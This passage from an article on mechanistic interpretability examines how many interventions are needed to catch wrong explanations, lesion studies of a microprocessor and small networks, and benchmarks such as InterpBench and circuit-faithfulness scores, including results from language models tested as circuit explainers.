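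The approximation holds for small p because ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For a 95 percent chance of seeing an error at least once, an investigator needs 29 interventions if the error occurs in 10 percent of cases and 299 if it occurs in 1 percent. With 30 interventions, the investigator would miss the 1 percent error 74 percent of the time. Thirty tests without a mistake are still compatible, at the 95 percent level, with an explanation that is wrong in up to 9.5 percent of cases.

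Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues checked this scaling on transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a program into network weights that carry it out exactly. Each transformer ranked the numbers in a sequence by size. The broken explanation gave the first number the highest rank whenever it should have had the lowest, which happens with probability 1/$\ell$ in a random sequence of $\ell$ different numbers.

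They tested nine lengths between 2 and 15, and the number of interventions needed for 95 percent detection rose roughly linearly with length. Their own calculation gives about $2.5\ell$. The formula above also gives 5 interventions for length 2, but it gives 44 for length 15, where theirs gives 38. In both calculations, the number of interventions needed depends on how rare the error is, and a larger transformer doesn't by itself need more.

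The fraction p depends on how the experimenter samples, so it can be tiny in random tests and large in a search for rare realisations. An investigator explaining one surprising output should therefore test the explanation on the prompt that produced it, since the output may be surprising because it belongs to the rare fraction.

### What a low error leaves open

The CAE evaluates an explanation together with an abstraction map supplied in advance, so a flexible enough map might give a wrong explanation a good score. The researchers reduce this risk by assigning each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable, but they acknowledge that some risk remains.

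All the high-level models in the benchmark are also deterministic. Some of the low-level simulations are random, and for those the researchers compare distributions over fresh runs. To ask what would have happened on the same run, they would have to specify how the random draws at the two levels correspond, which they leave for future work. The lack of such a correspondence also made it hard to say whether an edit would have changed a sampled token.

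More fundamentally, the score validates an explanation but doesn't identify the cause of an output. Suppose the toy network really did compute $h_1$ OR $h_2$. The rule "Y = 1 whenever S is at least 1" would then have an error of zero in both forms. If someone set S to 1 and saw Y = 1, we still wouldn't know whether $h_1$ or $h_2$ was responsible. Both realisations would always produce that output, so updating on it with Bayes' rule would leave the realisation weights unchanged. In general, when a high-level explanation is exact, every realisation of an intervention gives the same output, so we can't use the output to infer which realisation occurred.

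### Removing parts of a microprocessor

One of the benchmark's ten systems, the MOS 6502 processor, has a longer history as a test case. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of this processor, which was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They chose it because engineers understand it at every level, from single transistors to whole instructions.

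The chip has 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording removed them one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped some games but not others.

The removals correctly showed that Donkey Kong couldn't start without certain transistors that the other games didn't need, but they didn't show what those transistors do. Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that these are "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. Similarly, ablating a component of a language model may establish that an output needed that component, but not that the component represents the topic of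 the prompt.

The 1,565 removals that had no effect are also ambiguous. Some of those transistors may have had backups, and others may belong to parts of the chip that these games don't use when starting up.

Measuring activity was no more reliable. Jonas and Kording show five transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none was directly related to it. A method that infers influence from how well one signal predicts another found some real connections between parts of the chip, but missed the accumulator's influence on other registers when the chip ran the game Pitfall.

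The 2026 benchmark did much better on this chip, but its task was easier. It described the processor at three levels (transistors, logic gates and instructions) and compared the contents of the registers across them. The researchers chose the registers and supplied the map, whereas Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would discover things like registers at all. The benchmark also never treats a single transistor as a variable, so its scores can't be used to attribute an output to one.

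### Lesion studies of artificial networks

Neuroscientists have also tested artificial neural networks, whose parts they can damage in any combination. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a small network that plays an arcade game. They removed each unit and connection individually and compared the results with those of removing several at once. On a network this small, such exhaustive testing can serve as a reference for methods that require less computation, because it includes the joint effects that single removals miss.

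In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) disturbed several units together and tracked each unit's contribution over time. As the title indicates, a unit's activity can differ from its contribution, because later parts of the network transform its signal. For example, in the toy network's state (1,1,0), $h_2$ is as active as $h_1$ but contributes nothing to the output.

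Other studies remove whole groups of units. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained 20 networks on several decision tasks, held groups of units at zero, including all those whose activity fell as the value of an option rose, and measured how much worse the networks then performed. This is a high-level intervention whose implementation is fully specified, but the change in performance is the effect of removing the whole group and doesn't show which units in it mattered.

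### Language models with planted circuits

Transformers compiled with Tracr have unusual weights, so success on them may not carry over to trained models. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits, is a compromise. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), InterpBench's makers start from a compiled model and train a new one whose components respond to interchange interventions as the compiled ones do. The training also penalises any contribution from components outside the circuit.

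Khan and colleagues used 84 of these circuits, with 163 components, to test whether language models can explain what each component does. The models received the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, and could run experiments. They had to assign each component one of five roles, describe what it did, and work out the circuit's task.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
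|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

The role figures look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, and always giving that answer would score 44 percent. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model averaged only a little over half marks. The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed, but more often went wrong when testing those hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete or their code failed. The circuits are small, averaging two components each, and the training that plants them discourages the redundancy that makes attribution difficult in ordinary models.

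### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a common score for circuits, which measures how close the model's output stays to the original when a researcher replaces all signals from outside the circuit. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks on ordinary language models with previously published circuits, including the sentences about Mary and John. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size and counted how often the circuit with the better score matched the full model's answers less often on new prompts.

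For circuits found by four automatic methods, the score preferred the worse one in this share of pairs:

| Replacement for outside signals | Ordinary language models | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The differences were often small. When the replacement values came from another prompt, the wrongly preferred circuits in ordinary models matched one to two percentage points fewer answers on average, and each test used only 100 prompts. When the replacement values were zeros, some losses were much larger. Geng and colleagues judged which circuit was better by running each one with outside signals taken from other prompts, which is not a neutral measure.

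They think the errors arise because the remaining components receive unfamiliar inputs. To test this, they picked 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections was enough. But they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the figure of 96 doesn't measure how often similar restorations would overturn a correct ranking.

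This makes it harder to interpret tests that disturb unmapped components. Disturbing them can expose a backup route that an explanation wrongly omits, but it can also deprive a correct circuit of the ordinary signals it needs. In the threshold experiment, the extra disturbances similarly raised the valid explanation's error.

The reverse test removes the circuit and keeps everything else. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a particular prompt, uses this test to check whether the circuit is necessary. The rest of the network performed badly whichever method had chosen the circuit, although the circuits varied in quality. Removing a poor circuit can also damage the model, so poor performance without a circuit is only weak evidence that the circuit is a good one.

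### Published circuits as an answer key

Ordinary language models have no planted circuit, so researchers often compare a new method's results with the 26 attention heads that earlier work identified for the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 Small. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, the ten heads that a new method ranked highest were all among the 26. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't account for the other 16 heads, and the earlier work relied on ablation and patching to identify the 26. If those techniques missed a redundant head, a method that found it would score lower.

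In Geng and colleagues' results, the reference circuits varied widely in how often they matched the full model's answers. The planted InterpBench circuits matched between 97 and 100 percent of the time, and the published circuit for the Mary and John sentences matched 99 percent. But the published circuit for completing descriptions of Python functions matched only 34 percent, and circuits of the same size from one automatic method averaged 37 percent.
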